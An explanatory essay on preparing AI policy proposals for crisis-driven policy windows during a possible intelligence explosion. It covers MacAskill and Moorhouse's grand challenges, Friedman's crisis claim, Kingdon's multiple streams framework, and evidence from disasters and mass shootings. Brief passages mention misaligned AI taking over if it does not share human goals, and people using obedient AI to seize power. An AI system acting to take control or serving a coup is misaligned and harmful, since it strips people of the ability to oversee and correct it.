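# Policy windows and ready-made proposals for an intelligence explosion

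## The case for preparing proposals before an intelligence explosion

A policy window is a short period in which a large policy change that politics normally blocks becomes possible. A ready-made proposal is a policy written in advance, in a form that a government or company can adopt quickly, such as a bill, a draft order, a treaty text or a company rule. They matter for artificial intelligence because some researchers expect AI to speed up science and technology so sharply that governments would face many large decisions within a few years, with little time to draft policies. One argument for starting early is that a crisis may open a policy window without much warning, and the people in charge will then use the proposals that already exist.

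The argument combines work from two fields. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, describe the decisions that may be coming and explain why some of them cannot wait. The claim about crises comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who made it four decades earlier with quite different policies in mind.

### What an intelligence explosion would involve

The computer scientist I. J. Good used the term "intelligence explosion" in 1964 for what would follow the first smarter-than-human machine, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes the usual mechanism, a feedback loop in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, which then design even more capable ones. The term here covers the whole period in which AI speeds up research, including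 AI research, so much that decades of progress happen in a few years.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) begin by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the number of AI "researchers" the world could run grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running AI systems rises about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a system at a given level of ability falls about tenfold. As long as AI does little of the world's research, this growth barely affects total research effort. Once AI effort matches human effort, the total starts to grow at nearly the AI rate.

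Technological progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easy discoveries are made first and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Taking both into account, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of technological progress in a decade would take at least a 600-fold rise in total research effort over that decade, or somewhat less than a doubling every year. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing and no software feedback loop takes hold, still gives a ten-million-fold rise, so moderate errors in the growth rates matter little. The conclusion would fail if AI could not replace human researchers across most of their work, or if physical experiments slowed progress far more than this requirement allows for. MacAskill and Moorhouse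 think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. These figures appear in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September by Alan Chan, Christoph Winter, Geoffrey Hinton and many others. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators spent 11 weeks examining the company. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they estimate Anthropic improves its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that they tentatively attribute about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending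 on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

A doubling at one company is far less than a century of progress in a decade. According to CSET, some observers see AI-assisted research as the early stages of Good's loop, while others see something closer to the arrival of modern programming languages or spreadsheets. The GovAI paper calls an explosion far from certain, since limits on computing power or diminishing returns could prevent it. It also warns that once one begins, "the window for action may close", a line quoted in Olson (2026), *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. "Window" here means the time in which people can still act at all. A policy window is shorter, because politics may block every large change for most of that time.

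### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how it is handled significantly changes how well the future goes. One such challenge is the loss of human control to misaligned AI, which they leave mostly to other writers. They focus on the rest of a long list.

One risk is that people will use AI to seize power. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can desert. An automated army and bureaucracy that always followed orders would remove that check, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it would make coups more likely in democracies too.

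Another issue concerns digital minds, meaning AI systems or other computer-based beings that might have morally relevant experiences or interests. There are no agreed criteria for consciousness in a machine, yet companies may build such systems in vast numbers. Companies will also have commercial reasons to make some systems seem human and to train others to deny that they have moral standing. Familiar rules may not work for digital minds. For example, if every running copy of an AI had a vote, power would go to whichever system copied itself fastest.

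Offworld resources are a more speculative case. Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, and a country or company that built industry in space first could turn a brief technological lead into lasting dominance without attacking anyone. Forethought's later list, *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, includes space governance, but Forethought is much less confident that it matters now than it is about the other projects, because space may become relevant only late in an intelligence explosion.

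The pace makes such problems hard. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Human thought and institutional schedules do not speed up with technology. In 2020, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the delay may have been due to a rule requiring 15 days' public notice.

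### Leaving the problems to aligned superintelligence

An obvious objection to preparing proposals is that the only thing worth working on now is alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. On this view, if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, does not share human goals, it will take over, and nobody will get to decide about issues such as asteroid mining. If it does share them, it will solve the remaining problems better than anyone could today.

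MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this objection. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, the work of a chemist who searches by hand for new drug candidates today will soon matter very little. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect late in the intelligence explosion. But they give several reasons why the objection fails for other challenges.

Some challenges will arrive before superintelligence can help with them. People who want to seize a country could do it with AI of intermediate ability, and a takeover with willing humans already in high office looks easier than one by AI systems alone. Nobody could then ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the people who had seized power would control it. This reply is hard to rebut because it already assumes that alignment works and the superintelligence does what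 its controllers want.

In other cases, the chance to deal with a challenge closes long before the challenge arrives. States are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. They note that the last significant space agreement lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so a new one could still be in force during an intelligence explosion. That precedent is weaker than it looks, though, because for decades almost nobody could profit from breaking the old rules.

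States take years to negotiate a treaty or found an agency, and superintelligence might not shorten this much. Politicians and chief executives hold their posts for years, so those in office when the intelligence explosion begins may stay there through most of it. They will make decisions based on what they already know.

The last reply is that people can strike some bargains only while they don't know who will win, a condition MacAskill and Moorhouse call a veil of ignorance. Suppose one country has an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence first and taking everything, and its rival has a 20% chance. If they agree to split power and resources 80 to 20 whoever wins, each side's share equals what it could expect on average from the race. But if the first part of a fortune matters more to its owner than the last part, both sides should prefer the certain share. Once the winner is known, it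 has no reason to agree, because it would be giving away at least a fifth of everything for nothing. Similarly, almost everyone within a country might now support rules against a takeover by a small group, but fewer will once some people can see that they belong to the group.

The weak point of such a deal is enforcement, because each side has to believe that the other will keep its promise after winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to make such commitments credible. They suggest that AI could help, but AI good enough to enforce the deal may arrive around the time the likely winner becomes obvious.

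### Friedman's claim about crises

Most of these replies call for action soon, such as signing a treaty, agreeing on a norm or striking a bargain. Someone could accept the whole argument and still see little point in writing proposals because they doubt that governments will act in time, and Friedman's claim answers that doubt.

In a preface written for the 1982 reissue of *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman argued that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around." He therefore saw the job of people like himself as developing alternatives to existing policies and keeping them available until "the politically impossible becomes the politically inevitable". The passage is on page ix of the 1982 reissue; some writers cite pages xiii–xiv, which are the page numbers in the 2002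 edition.

Two other remarks in the same preface qualify the famous one. Friedman credited experience, including the Vietnam War, inflation and high taxes, rather than books for making the public friendlier to his ideas since 1962. He also reported that twenty years had brought little practical change. Of the fourteen government activities he had called unjustified, only the peacetime draft had ended.

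The claim adds to MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument a second way that early work can help. A proposal that nobody adopts now may still be useful years later, when a crisis makes it the most readily available plan. Much of the preparation also takes few resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts.

*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to AI policy in Washington. Its author found officials easy to meet and often sympathetic, but nothing happened after the meetings. The essay suggests that officials are waiting for an opening and think it pointless, or even harmful, to push before one comes. It recommends publicly predicting likely crises, writing proposals that officials could carry out, and having those proposals ready when a prediction comes true.

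Writing a proposal in advance and holding it until a crisis works better for some of the challenges above than for others. A draft law against AI-assisted coups could wait until a scare makes the danger clear. Drafting a treaty early saves months of writing, but negotiation and ratification would still take years. A bargain behind the veil of ignorance is the least suited to waiting, because it depends on leaders not knowing who is ahead, and the crisis that gets them to negotiate may also show them.

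A weaker version of the deferral objection also survives. AI systems can draft a bill far faster than a committee can, so a stock of finished texts might be of little use by the time of a crisis. But preparation does more than save drafting time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials may be unable to use the best AI because of procurement or privacy rules, or may not trust its advice. Officials who have known an idea for years and heard its critics can act on it in a way they probably could not act on a text that an AI system wrote that morning. If so, early work is useful as much for informing people as for producing documents.

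### Five conditions for the payoff

Five things have to go right for a prepared proposal to succeed in the way Friedman describes, though his statement makes adoption sound almost automatic.

1. A window has to open. Change may come so gradually that no single moment forces a decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, for example when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. A crisis may also not be the only way in: a commenter on *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* objected that the Trump administration made many radical changes without one.

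2. The proposal has to be acceptable by then. A crisis widens the range of policies that politicians will consider, but it may not widen it far enough for legal rights for digital minds, say, if most of them are meeting the idea for the first time.

3. It has to reach the people who decide. They, or someone they trust, must know that it exists and where to find it. They will have other offers too, since every think tank and lobby can prepare a binder of its own.

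4. It has to fit the event. Rules for property in space will not help a government in the middle of a cyberattack. The fit can be loose, and the same essay gives the example of American drug-law reforms after the thalidomide disaster, but officials need some way to present the proposal as an answer to what has just happened.

5. It has to arrive in time, both before political attention moves on and before events make the measure useless. The GovAI paper's authors describe a scenario in which a year's worth of AI advances takes a matter of weeks, as Olson reports. A law that needs a year to take effect would be no use there, however quickly a legislature passed it.

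Trying to meet one condition can make another harder to meet. Wording broad enough to suit many events may leave officials with too much to settle in the few days they have. Advocates who press a strange idea early to make it familiar risk ending up in what the LessWrong essay calls the "not serious" bucket, where officials stay friendly but stop listening to their later suggestions.

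## How problems, proposals and politics come together

Friedman's claim that people in a crisis use the ideas "lying around" leaves out how someone picks one of those ideas, connects it to the crisis and gets it past everyone who could stop it. The best-known theory of this process is the multiple streams framework, which the political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984. Kingdon argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, an available proposal and favourable politics come together, and that each usually develops on its own. He adapted the idea from a theory about how universities make decisions.

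### The garbage can model

Members of a university often have unclear or conflicting goals, learn by trial and error what works, and drift in and out of meetings depending on what else they have to do. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) used universities as their main example in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*. They argued that many organisations work quite differently from the textbook account of decisions, in which people start with a problem, search for options and choose the best one.

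The model treats decisions in such an organisation as the product of four largely independent flows. Problems are whatever people inside or outside the organisation worry about. Solutions are things people have produced, and they may exist before anyone has a use for them. A computer salesman in 1972, for example, had a product and needed to find a customer with a problem it could solve. Participants come and go. Choice opportunities are occasions when the organisation has to decide something, such as whom to hire or how to spend a budget. Cohen and colleagues compare a choice opportunity to a garbage can into which people throw the problems and solutions they have at the time. The outcome depends on what is in the can when the decision has to be made, so the timing of a solution can matter as much as its merit.

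Cohen and colleagues wrote a computer simulation to work out what this picture implies. Each run had 10 choices, 20 problems and 10 participants, and lasted 20 periods. A problem could attach to one choice at a time, and a choice went through once participants had put in enough "energy" (roughly, time and effort) to cover all the problems attached to it. In each period, participants and problems moved to whichever available choice was closest to completion. The researchers varied how much energy a problem required, which problems could attach to which choices, who could take part in which choices, and which participants had the most energy. Three settings for each of these and four combinations of arrival orders gave 324 runs.

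Participants could complete a choice by solving its problems, by "oversight" before any problem had attached to it, or by "flight" after its problems had moved elsewhere. Suppose a choice has four problems that each need 3.3 units of energy, and the whole staff can supply 3.3 units a period. Solving all four problems would take four periods. But if they all move to another choice after two periods, the energy requirement drops to zero and the decision goes through at once, with none of the problems solved.

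On average, nine of the ten choices were completed, yet 12.3 of the 20 problems were still unsolved at the end. Only 40% of completed choices solved a problem, with the share at 55% when problems needed little energy and about a third when they needed more. Important choices solved problems less often than unimportant ones. In runs with a hierarchy, flight or oversight accounted for 86% of the important choices that came up early, compared with 54% of the unimportant ones.

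These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, not from observations of a real university. The verbal theory matches particular solutions with particular problems, but the simulation represents all solutions by a single number, 0.6, which scales down the energy that participants supply. The runs therefore show how an organisation can keep making decisions while solving few problems, but they provide no evidence that preparing a solution in advance helps.

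Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the program and found that its agents move in lockstep, very unlike the fluid process the verbal theory describes. This is probably because one rule sends every agent to the choice closest to completion. The model's influence comes more from the verbal theory than from the program, but Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, still consider it by far the most influential agent-based model of how organisations decide.

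### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon applied this model to the US federal government. He kept problems and solutions as separate streams. He merged participants and choice opportunities into a single stream of politics, as Signé explains in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026).

Kingdon's evidence came mainly from interviews. Kingdon (2011), in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies, 1976, 1977, 1978, 1979 [United States]*, the archive of his data, documents 247 interviews over four summers with civil servants, congressional staff, lobbyists, journalists and others who worked on health or transport policy. He took notes instead of taping so that people would speak freely. Two coders then rated how important each interviewee considered various actors and problems, and in most of the analysis something counted as important only if the interviewee raised it unprompted. Kingdon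 also used 23 case studies. He did not choose the interviewees at random, and they came from two policy areas in one country. The interviews are good evidence of how insiders explain the rise and fall of issues, but they cannot show what share of ready proposals was ever used.

The problem stream consists of conditions that policymakers have come to see as problems. Policymakers don't have time for every problem, so something has to draw their attention to one. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *From policy theory to application*, list the usual causes: a worsening indicator, such as housing affordability; a sudden, visible, harmful event, such as a flood (a "focusing event"); or feedback that an existing programme is failing. Even a major event may hold attention only briefly unless it strengthens a worry that policymakers already had.

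Proposals develop in the policy stream, among specialists in government, universities, consultancies and interest groups. They circulate papers, testify, talk over lunch, and criticise and recombine each other's ideas in what Kingdon called a "policy primeval soup". The ideas that survive are usually those that look workable and affordable and that specialists and politicians can accept. Getting people used to an idea, which Kingdon called softening up, can take years, while attention can move from one problem to another in days. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, conclude that people may therefore have to produce solutions before anyone is paying attention to the problem, as Friedman advised.

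The political stream covers who is in government and the legislature, what organised interests want, and the national mood. Policymakers act on what they believe the mood to be, even if they are wrong. Herweg and colleagues describe a study of German labour market reforms in which Zohlnhöfer used memoirs and other sources to show that key politicians had misjudged the mood.

Kingdon treated the streams as mostly independent. But Cairney and Zahariadis note that attention to a problem may rise and last only if policymakers know that a solution already exists. If they are right, a proposal can be useful before any window opens, because it makes officials more willing to treat a condition as a problem. For example, officials who see no way to deal with the moral status of digital minds have a good reason to avoid the subject.

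### How windows open and close

A window can open from the problem side, when an indicator worsens or an event occurs that policymakers consider important. It can also open from the political side, when a government changes, a new minister takes over or the national mood shifts. Interest groups rarely open one, because they spend most of their effort blocking or amending proposals already under discussion. Problem windows are mostly unexpected, but people can prepare for windows that might open after scheduled elections.

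An open policy window leads to change only if someone uses it. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. They invest time, money and reputation in a proposal and connect it to a problem and a political opportunity, a step he called coupling. *The opening of a policy window* (Crossley, 2022) quotes one of Kingdon's interviewees comparing advocates to surfers who will miss the big wave if they aren't "ready to paddle" when it comes.

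Many successful entrepreneurs hold office. Ken Livingstone, as Mayor of London, tied his re-election to the success of the congestion charge. In Alberta, a physician who believed in the benefits of exercise became the minister responsible for schools and used the post to introduce daily physical activity. Herweg and colleagues separate the two roles that such people combine: the policy entrepreneur, who develops the proposal and may be an outsider, and the "political entrepreneur", an elected leader who assembles a majority for it. A think tank with a draft law on AI-assisted coups can fill only the first role, so it has to find a legislator who will use political capital to support the draft.

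Kingdon gave several reasons why policy windows close. The people involved may feel that they have dealt with the problem, or give up after failing to get action. The event that opened the window may fade, or a sympathetic official may leave. Sometimes nobody has a proposal ready, which early drafting is meant to prevent. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, most windows close before anyone can exploit them.

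Kingdon argued that success in one area can also spread to others, because advocates can reuse the precedent and the coalition. Congress, for example, deregulated the airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980. The European Union's reform of its sugar policy had a similar effect on trade and development policy, according to research that Bolukbasi and Yıldırım discuss in *Institutions in the politics of policy change* (2022). An author of several related proposals therefore has reason to care which one goes first, since passing a modest measure may help an ambitious one more than years of argument would.

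### Solutions in search of problems

Later researchers distinguish the two kinds of window more sharply than Kingdon did. After a flood or a cyberattack, officials have a problem and look for a solution, which Zahariadis calls consequential coupling. A new government often arrives with favourite policies and looks for problems that would justify them, which he calls doctrinal coupling. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım therefore recommend that entrepreneurs tailor the solution to the problem where problems tend to open windows, and have a finished solution ready where politics tends to open them. They cite research by Liu and Jayakar that found the first pattern in India, where policy usually changes in small steps, and the second in China, where it tends to change in larger ones.

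A proposal may need two versions, one for use after an attack and one for an incoming administration. In the first, a bill on the security of AI companies could leave blanks for the cause and scale of the attack, so that staff can adapt it within days. The second would mainly need to fit the party's programme and have a supporter on the transition team, both well before the election.

Another refinement splits the policy window in two. Kingdon set out to explain how subjects get onto the agenda, the list of matters government is paying attention to, but many of those matters go no further. Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer therefore distinguish an agenda window, which ends with a worked-out proposal, from a decision window, in which politicians bargain over whether to adopt it. Øvald (2024), whose revision Signé summarises, finds that the first stage typically produces only a commitment to act,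 with the details still open. If so, a crisis that gets leaders to promise action on AI would leave much of the content undecided, giving drafters a second chance to supply it and their opponents a chance to rewrite it.

Institutions affect how long a policy window must stay open for a measure to pass. Each body that can block the measure adds time, so a single-party government with a parliamentary majority can act in a window that would be too short for a US president facing a hostile Congress. Institutions also affect who can be a policy entrepreneur. In Norway, research suggests that people close to the cabinet have by far the best chance of succeeding, especially on sensitive issues, while in the United States an advocate who fails with the federal government can try a state government. When the powers of different bodies are unclear, as in parts of EU policy, windows can stay open longer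 because one reform disrupts related policy areas.

Some actors may be powerful enough to do more than wait for an opportunity. Signé reports that Khanal and colleagues (2025) call large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs". Such companies can influence which problems officials notice, offer their own products as the answer, and pay for lobbying and research. This undermines the assumption that the streams of problems, proposals and politics run independently. An outside group's prepared proposal on AI policy would compete with proposals from companies that have also helped to define the problem.

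### Testing the framework

Researchers use the framework widely. A review by Jones and colleagues found 311 studies that applied it, covering at least 65 countries. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the main later summaries. They judged that 334 of these, about one in ten, actually applied the framework, with the yearly number of applications rising from 19 to 59. Health, governance and the environment made up about two-thirds of the studies, and technology was among the smaller categories.

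Those numbers measure the framework's popularity. Herweg and colleagues report that reviews by Jones and colleagues and by Cairney and Jones found that most scholars do not test its hypotheses. Jones's team also found that authors use the same terms but define them differently. In research on the European Union, every study that Herweg and Zahariadis reviewed defined the political stream differently. Case studies cannot together test the framework if each uses "window" in its own sense.

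Several critics trace the trouble to the streams metaphor. Howlett, McConnell and Perl warn in *Kingdon à la Carte* against confusing a metaphor with a model. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) argue in *Who Is a Stream?* that saying streams "flow and interact" describes no mechanism and leaves it unclear who acts in each one. They propose assigning a group to each stream: experts who define problems, people committed to particular policy tools, and coalitions that fight over adoption. Most people who write ready-made proposals fit the second group fairly well, since they favour a certain tool, such as licensing or liability, whatever the problem.

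The most damaging criticism of the framework is that researchers can identify a window only afterwards. They can explain any policy change by saying that a window was open, and any lack of change by saying that the window never opened or that nobody managed the coupling. Used this way, the framework fits every outcome and so cannot predict any of them. The political scientist Paul Sabatier criticised it in 2007 as hard to falsify. Cairney and Zahariadis raised the related worry that it serves as a "deus ex machina", though Zahariadis is also one of its main defenders.

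The defenders reply that they can set the definitions before looking at the result. Their central hypothesis is that the agenda is more likely to change if a window opens, the streams are ready and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. Herweg and colleagues set out what a researcher should look for in each part of this hypothesis.

| Part | What a researcher has to show |
|---|---|
| Problem stream | An indicator, event or feedback drew attention to a condition, and someone framed it successfully as a problem |
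| Policy stream | At least one available proposal meets the criteria for survival |
| Political stream | A minister or influential legislator backs the proposal and will try to assemble a majority |
| Problem window | An indicator worsens, feedback is bad or an event occurs, and policymakers consider it relevant, for example because it threatens their re-election |
| Political window | The government or legislature changes, or the national mood shifts |
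| Policy entrepreneur | An identifiable person or group spends time, energy, money or reputation on the change |

With definitions like these, a researcher can find windows that led to nothing and ask what was missing. Zahariadis did this for the 1993 privatisation of British Rail. He identified four political windows and two problem windows between 1974 and 1992, compared the failed couplings with the successful one, and found that the entrepreneur's position and strategy accounted for much of the difference in outcome. Herweg and colleagues acknowledge that such studies are rare.

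The reply answers part of the criticism, since researchers can date an election or a flood before the outcome is known. It is harder to establish whether policymakers "considered it relevant", because the evidence often comes from interviews and memoirs in which people already know the outcome. Coupling is vaguer still. Herweg and colleagues say that most studies treat it as a black box or summarise it in passing, as the study of physical activity in Alberta did in one sentence. The central hypothesis also concerns only likelihood, so no single case can refute it. Testing it would require applying the same measures to many windows, including failed ones.

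Quantitative work of that kind is scarce. Travis and Zahariadis (2002) applied the framework to US foreign aid and measured the political stream by which party held the presidency and the Senate. That measure is easy to repeat but leaves out most of what Kingdon meant by politics. Other studies test a single link in the framework. Schiff (2024), whose work Signé describes, examined whether public attention to AI on social media leads to attention in Congress. It did overall, but when Schiff separated the topics, the effect held for economic issues and disappeared for ethical ones. If the pattern persists, a public outcry about the treatment of digital minds would do less to put the issue on Congress's agenda than a comparable outcry about jobs.

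### Predicting what happens to a proposal

For someone writing a proposal today, the framework is most useful for finding what the proposal lacks. A draft treaty that no government official has seen, that specialists consider unworkable and that nobody is paid to promote will probably fail even if a crisis makes its subject urgent. The writer can check for each of these weaknesses now and fix some of them. The framework also suggests that a good proposal with no advocate is less likely to succeed than it looks. According to Mukherjee and Howlett, Cairney and Jones concluded that successful policy entrepreneurs are usually well-connected insiders, and that even they can do only what circumstances allow.

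The framework also supports some forecasts about timing. The United States will elect a president in November 2028, and a political window may open whoever wins. An author can work back from that date to decide when to introduce an idea to officials and campaign staff. The framework also describes how an AI accident could open a window, but it can't be used to predict when one will occur or whether it will be the kind that the proposal addresses.

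Kingdon's framework also can't be used to estimate the probability that a proposal will be adopted. Neither his interviews nor the later case studies include a count of all the proposals that were ready when a window opened, so there is no adoption rate to apply to a new one. Having a proposal ready may be nearly essential for using a short window, but it may add little to the chance of success if twenty other groups have one too. The framework is a weak guide to which of those proposals will succeed. Some can be ruled out on technical quality and political acceptability, but after that much depends on who has access to policymakers that week.

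Kingdon described a policy process in which specialists had years to work on ideas between bursts of attention. In an intelligence explosion, new problems could arrive faster than specialists could absorb them, which would make work done beforehand more valuable. But the same speed would make proposals go out of date sooner. Studies of health and transport in the 1970s offer little help in deciding which effect would be larger.

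## How often crises bring policy change, and how long the opportunity lasts

A proposal written for use in a crisis depends on the crisis opening a policy window, and Kingdon's interviews don't show how often that happens. In two large later studies, one of natural disasters and one of mass shootings, crises led to reform less often than famous examples suggest, and some of the laws that followed were the opposite of what many reformers wanted.

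### What makes an event a focusing event

Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" but used it loosely, for a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*, made the term precise enough to measure. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, quotes his definition in full. A focusing event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm or point to worse harm to come, and the harm must fall on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time.

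Birkland called these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand whether one will change the political agenda. His criteria let researchers choose events by features visible when they happened, then count how many led to any change.

A focusing event can change an agenda by drawing attention from journalists and legislators. It also mobilises groups that had been losing the argument, who can now say that the harm would not have happened "if only" the government had listened. And it changes how leaders weigh their options, because the harm from doing nothing is now visible. According to DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues in *During Disaster* (2021), the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But opponents mobilise too. On divisive subjects, DeLeo and colleagues write, advocates flood the debate with their own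 account of the problem to crowd out their rivals' accounts. They give the example of school shootings, which get plenty of attention but often lead to no policy change.

### Natural disasters in 85 countries

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether disasters push governments to adopt better policies for reducing disaster risk. It used data from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN-coordinated plan that countries adopted in 2005. Governments scored their own progress on 22 activities from 1 to 5, in four rounds between 2007 and 2015. The researchers calculated the change in each country's average score between the first two rounds and the last two. They compared this change with the number of disasters in 2007–2011 and with the deaths, people affected and economic losses, all measured against the country's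 own history because a storm that is routine in one place may be a shock in another.

About 74% of the countries reported improvement and 20% reported a decline, but disasters explained almost none of the difference. The correlation was very weak and slightly negative, whichever baseline period the researchers used. Japan's economic losses were 3.4 times its 30-year average in a period including the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident, yet its score did not change. Chile's losses were 5.5 times its average, and it reported the second-largest improvement. The largest was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

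Governments scored themselves, and the study has other limits too. The disasters date from the same years as the baseline scores. A country that reformed within months of a 2008 flood would already have scored higher in the 2009–2011 round, which would make its later improvement look smaller. The design is therefore better at detecting slow change than the quick change expected from a policy window. The disaster database also includes events with as few as ten deaths, many of which no government would treat as a national crisis. Even so, if disasters reliably led to lasting improvements in prevention, the study should have found some sign of it across 85 countries.

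In Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Nohrstedt suggests that much depends on the political aftermath, when people question decision makers and how well they had prepared. Leaders under that pressure may promise reform or insist that the existing system is sound.

### Mass shootings and state gun laws

Mass shootings allow a cleaner test, because nobody can predict which American state will have one in a given year. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 firearm laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014. They counted shootings in which at least four people died, excluding gang violence, other crimes and family killings. They compared changes in gun legislation in states that had a shooting with changes in states that did not.

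Mass shootings caused about 0.13% of gun deaths, but a state's legislators introduced 15% more firearm bills in the year after one, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each death in a mass shooting had roughly the same effect on the number of bills introduced as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides, although the researchers call this estimate imprecise.

Over the whole period, legislatures passed about one firearm bill in six. If the extra bills introduced after mass shootings passed at the same rate, they would produce about two additional laws for every five shootings. The researchers' direct estimate is a 9% rise in laws enacted, which is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The party in control made a large difference, as these estimates by Luca and colleagues show.

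| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm bills introduced | Up 48% | Up 11%, not significant |
| Firearm laws enacted | Up 32% | Up 7%, not significant |
| Laws loosening gun restrictions | Up 115% | Down, not significant |
| Laws tightening gun restrictions | No significant effect | No significant effect |

In the year after the shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, Florida passed a law allowing teachers to carry guns. Its supporters presented it as a response to the shooting, as supporters of gun control did with their own bills. Luca and colleagues point out that opponents of gun control were better organised in this period. Gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership.

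The figures on direction come from only 37% of the laws, because the people classifying them often disagreed or could not tell which way a law went. The comparison between states also misses any nationwide response to a shooting. Laws tightening restrictions did increase under both parties after shootings that killed ten or more people, though this result comes from just 11 cases. The average mass shooting may therefore be a poor guide to what follows an extreme event such as an AI catastrophe.

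Gun-control advocates have become better organised since then. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expects well-informed advocates to be ready with specific policies whenever the issue makes news. If he is right, later shootings should lead to more laws tightening restrictions, which would be some evidence that preparation works.

### How long attention lasts

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public discovers a problem with alarm and then loses interest as the costs of solving it become clear. DeLeo and colleagues likewise say the chance for policy change is short and lasts about as long as the public and media focus on the disaster and the recovery. They do not say how many weeks or months that is, and neither of the two large studies measured how fast attention fades.

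The gun study does show that legislators can still act after the news has moved on. Luca and colleagues measured television coverage in the ten days after each shooting. An extra hour of gun-related news was associated with 13% more gun bills, introduced over the following year. Many legislators had to wait, because a legislature can act only when in session and some do not meet every year. The 13% figure doesn't prove that news caused the bills, since deadlier shootings also get more coverage.

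In three well-known cases, Congress approved emergency money much faster than permanent rules. It passed its first emergency funding for COVID-19 two days after the bill was introduced. The Oil Pollution Act came about 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the Dodd–Frank Act, the main American banking reform after the financial crisis, became law 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Because all three efforts succeeded, they show how long a window can stay open rather than its typical length.

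### Sudden events and long crises

Crises that build slowly and last for years may hold attention longer than an earthquake, which is over in minutes. A disease that keeps spreading, for example, keeps producing new figures to report. DeLeo and colleagues examined mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record* and *The New York Times* in each quarter from 1995 to 2020. Excluding COVID-19, a rise of about 39,500 cases in a quarter went with 26% more entries in the *Congressional Record* and 48% more newspaper stories.

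COVID-19 failed most of Birkland's tests, since it was neither sudden nor confined to one place and officials knew of it before the public did, but it still dominated the agenda. The eleven laws that Congress had passed by the third quarter of 2020 mostly paid for relief and testing or relaxed existing rules, and none aimed to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues had only nine months of data, but they suggest that lawmakers struggling with a continuing emergency may not get round to learning from it. An intelligence explosion that brought one emergency after another could likewise keep AI on the agenda for years but leave lawmakers little time for anything except relief.

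Researchers also disagree about whether repeated events matter more than single ones. O'Donovan, cited by DeLeo and colleagues, found that one-off disasters rarely open policy windows and that experience builds up over time, including experience from nearby places. The larger studies give this little support. Nohrstedt and colleagues found no link between the number of disasters and policy change, and Luca and colleagues found no significant effect of a shooting on gun legislation in neighbouring states.

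### Four factors from Chatham House

These averages don't explain why Chile acted and Japan did not. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) look for explanations in individual cases. Their report, published in March by the London think tank Chatham House, starts from the view that competition between the United States and China has made binding international rules on AI close to impossible, and that only a crisis may change this.

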